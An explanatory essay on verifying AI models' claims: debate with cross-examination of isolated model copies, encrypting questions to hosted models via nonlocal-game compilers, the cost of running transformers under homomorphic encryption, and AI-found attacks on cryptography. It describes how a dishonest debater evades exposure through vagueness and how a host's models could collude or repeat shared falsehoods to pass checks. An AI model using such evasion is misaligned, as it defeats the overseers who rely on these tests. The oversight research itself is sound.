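Existing equipment can run nonlocal games between separate devices. Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games*, use these games to verify a prover's location, which classical messages alone cannot do if cheaters may collude. They also call their method a compiler, but it hides the questions through timing and geometry instead of encryption, and it needs several separated prover devices. Verifiers in different places each send a random share of a device's question, timed so that all the shares reach the claimed position together. The device hashes the shares to obtain its question and sends its answer to every verifier. The verifiers check the arrival times, the game's score and whether all copies of the answer match. Impostors elsewhere would have to give matching answers without enough time to confer,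 and a high score limits how well one party can predict another's answer.

The CHSH version needs only entangled pairs and local measurements of the kind laboratories have already demonstrated, and all the devices can be in one data centre. Kon and colleagues proved it secure in the quantum random oracle model when the verifiers and devices are suitably placed. Some other arrangements are open to an explicit attack, even if the game has a perfect quantum advantage.

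## Encrypted questions in place of isolated copies of an AI model

Some proposals for supervising AI models also depend on keeping provers apart. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who may know much less about the subject. Developers would train the model to win these debates, hoping an honest debater can usually expose a dishonest one.

A dishonest debater can escape exposure by being vague. Suppose it argues that a bridge is safe because the load stays below some limit. If its opponent asks whether "load" includes wind, it can choose whichever meaning suits the rest of its argument. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed cross-examination as a remedy in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). The opponent asks a copy of the debater that has not seen the later exchange, so the copy can't tell which meaning will be convenient.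 In an example from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), one debater questions a copy of the other from two moves earlier.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the same step consists of erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. In the theoretical model of debate, this raises the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, just as adding a second prover does for an interactive proof.

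*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formally defines debate so that the debaters and the verifier may all question independent copies of either debater. With a language model, one can run several copies or, with fewer resources, query the same model after removing the earlier messages. In the paper's protocol, debater A writes out every step of a computation, debater B points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that place. For a computation of T steps, the debaters need time proportional to T log T. The verifier's time grows only with log T, and it consults human judgement a constant number of times.

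A later analysis, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), covers computations that involve chance. A states the probability of each next bit, and B either accepts the figure or stops the debate to dispute it. If B disputes a figure, the verifier has to settle only that one.

None of these proposals encrypts the questions, and the compiler papers deal with servers and quantum devices, not language models. We therefore have to infer from the general theorems what encryption would add.

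### Who runs the copies

A developer who runs both copies can isolate them without encryption by starting two processes, giving each only its own question, and controlling which memory, files and network connections each can use. The developer can also read the inputs afterwards to confirm that neither copy received the other's question. Encryption would hide information that the developer can simply withhold, and would make every run far slower.

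A customer or regulator who questions a model over the internet can't do any of this, because the company hosting the model receives both questions and may process them together. The compiler theorems address this situation, and the prover is then everything the company controls, including its other models, its staff and its hardware. A theorem would limit how often they could together get a false claim accepted, but it would not show which model had answered.

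The company could keep its model's weights (the numbers learned in training) private, because homomorphic evaluation can combine unencrypted weights with encrypted inputs. But it could not screen encrypted questions for dangerous requests, so it might accept them only from auditors it trusts or only from a published list.

If one company runs both debaters and the opposing debater picks the cross-examination question, the company knows the question before it is encrypted, so encryption doesn't hide it from the company. To keep the questions hidden, the customer would have to draw them at random or run the opposing debater itself.

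### What a theorem would require

The customer needs a test that separated provers are unlikely to pass if the claim is false. If the customer sends all the encrypted questions at once, the test must also be sound against no-signalling strategies, and known tests of that kind mainly cover the outputs of deterministic programs. If the customer asks the questions one at a time and encrypts all but the last, the test only needs to be sound against local strategies. This holds for provers that run on classical computers, as today's language models do.

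Suppose a customer wants to check a hosted model's claim that it has fitted 200 exams into three time slots so that no student has a clash. This is the colouring problem again, with exams as vertices and slots as colours. The customer sends an encrypted question about one exam and receives an encrypted slot, then sends an unencrypted question about either the same exam or one that shares students with it. The attack on the colouring test fails because the model must send its first answer before the second question arrives.

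If every possible timetable puts at least 1% of the conflicting pairs in the same slot, each run catches a false claim with probability at least about 1/300. After 1,400 runs, the company's chance of escaping is below 1%. (A customer could simply read a timetable this small, so the method saves work only for much larger ones.)

The questions and answers must also be short, because the attacker in the soundness proof doubles in size with every bit of the encrypted question and its answer. An exam takes 8 bits and a slot takes 2, so together they make the attacker 1,024 times larger. A free-form question of 128 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 2,170 bits, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. But a question from a fixed list of 1,000 takes only 10 bits, however long its wording.

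The method needs a fixed rule for deciding whether the answers pass, because the attacker in the proof has to apply that rule to every possible first answer. If a person judged the answers, the attacker would need that person's verdict on thousands of combinations, but the usual assumptions about encryption cover only attackers that are algorithms. Suitable rules exist for checking timetables, formal proofs and the steps of a program, but usually not for judging whether advice is sound or a summary is fair.

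Compiling a debate this way would also require a new theorem, because the soundness of a debate relies on an opponent who wants to expose the cheater. In the multi-prover proofs that the compilers convert, all the provers may cheat together.

### Copies with the same weights

Encrypting the questions does not make the copies independent, because they still have the same weights, usually the same instructions, and possibly the same random seeds. In the formula for local strategies, all of this is part of the shared randomness r. If the model learned something false in training, every copy may repeat it, and their answers will then agree whether the questions are encrypted, the copies are isolated, or neither.

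A test is useful only if every fixed table of answers breaks some rule when the claim is false. The timetable test has this property, because if no valid timetable exists, no table of slots can satisfy all the pairs. Asking two copies a factual question and comparing their answers lacks this property, since identical copies can pass by giving the same wrong answer.

### The cost of running a transformer under encryption

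Most systems that run transformers (the usual kind of language model) on encrypted inputs use CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic. CKKS packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and can add and multiply them. Engineers have to replace the transformer's other functions with polynomials and regularly refresh the ciphertexts by bootstrapping.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, ran a model with eight billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. This took about 366 seconds, 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, THOR, which needed 1,651.9 seconds for the same task on the same hardware.

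Without encryption, the same pass should take roughly 10 milliseconds, because the GPU mainly has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights at two to three terabytes per second. By this estimate, encryption makes the model about 37,000 times slower.

For the same model with a single input token, the operation times listed in *MOAI* (2026) add up to about 24 seconds per layer, or 13 minutes for all 32 layers. These times are averaged over inputs that the system processes together, so they are not directly comparable with the 366 seconds. The large matrix multiplications in the feed-forward part of each layer take three quarters of the time.

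Encrypted data also takes up much more memory. *Cachemir* (2026), which describes tests on an A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, uses ciphertexts made of two lists of 65,536 coefficients, each up to 1,763 bits long. One ciphertext takes up to 29 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers, which would fit into 64 kilobytes unencrypted. The model's internal state for 128 tokens would fill at least 16 ciphertexts. Sixteen take up to 460 megabytes, compared with one megabyte for the unencrypted state.

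*TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight RTX 5090 GPUs than on four because the links between them were too slow. TurboFHE uses measured computation and transfer times to plan how to divide the work.

Longer answers take more time because each new token requires another pass. At 13 minutes per token, a model that generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering would take about nine days. The server can't detect where an encrypted answer ends, so it always has to run for the maximum length. The model also can't use an ordinary search engine, which can't process encrypted queries.

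A fixed list of questions avoids most of this computation. The company can run the model on every question without encryption, store the answers in a table, and let the customer retrieve one through PIR. With one-token answers, 1,000 questions would take about ten seconds by the estimate above, and a single encrypted pass is faster only if the list has more than about 37,000 questions. In the timetable example, the model produces the timetable once and each run only looks up a slot. Running the transformer under encryption 1,400 times would take almost six days.

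The table also avoids a problem with approximate arithmetic. If two possible answers have nearly equal scores, a small error in CKKS can change which one the model gives. An honest model could then fail a test that compares an encrypted answer with an unencrypted one.

### AI-assisted attacks on encryption

This assumes that the prover cannot break the encryption, and AI models have recently become much better at finding attacks. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results on 1,024-bit RSA, an outdated scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

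*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes two results. In the first, two AI agents repeated a laboratory attack that forges a digital signature. They used the equivalent of 391 years on one processor core, compared with 1,380 years in another group's experiment, mainly because of better code and organisation. The attack requires about four billion requests to the signing device, which the researchers simulated in software, and it doesn't reveal the secret key. The second result is a method for factoring many keys together that would reduce the work for each additional key by a factor of about 30, but nobody has implemented it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

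In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are not publishing their methods. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics.

The security of homomorphic encryption mostly depends on lattice problems such as LWE, so the RSA results do not weaken it. But AI models have found attacks on lattice schemes too. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human guidance, had halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme. Doubling the key size to compensate would remove many of HAWK's advantages.

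In late November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered with unreleased Claude models, for the lattice problems behind two of the NIST standards. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the algorithm is faster than earlier methods only in theory. At the sizes in use, it is far slower than known attacks, which are already much too slow to be a practical threat. An independent group of cryptographers estimated that breaking current encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, but they expect the attack to improve.

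*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that what matters is whether new algorithms make attacks feasible at the sizes people use. By that measure, the two lattice standards are still safe. This assessment does not carry over directly to homomorphic encryption, which uses much larger moduli, so a customer would need a separate estimate for the chosen parameters.

The company hosting the model may have found attacks that it has kept secret. Longer keys add a safety margin but slow evaluation. A deadline also helps, because soundness requires the encryption to hold only until the prover sends its last answer, whereas stored secrets may need protection for decades. The RSA forgery took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, while a customer who uses new keys for each run and retrieves answers from a prepared table could demand a reply within seconds.
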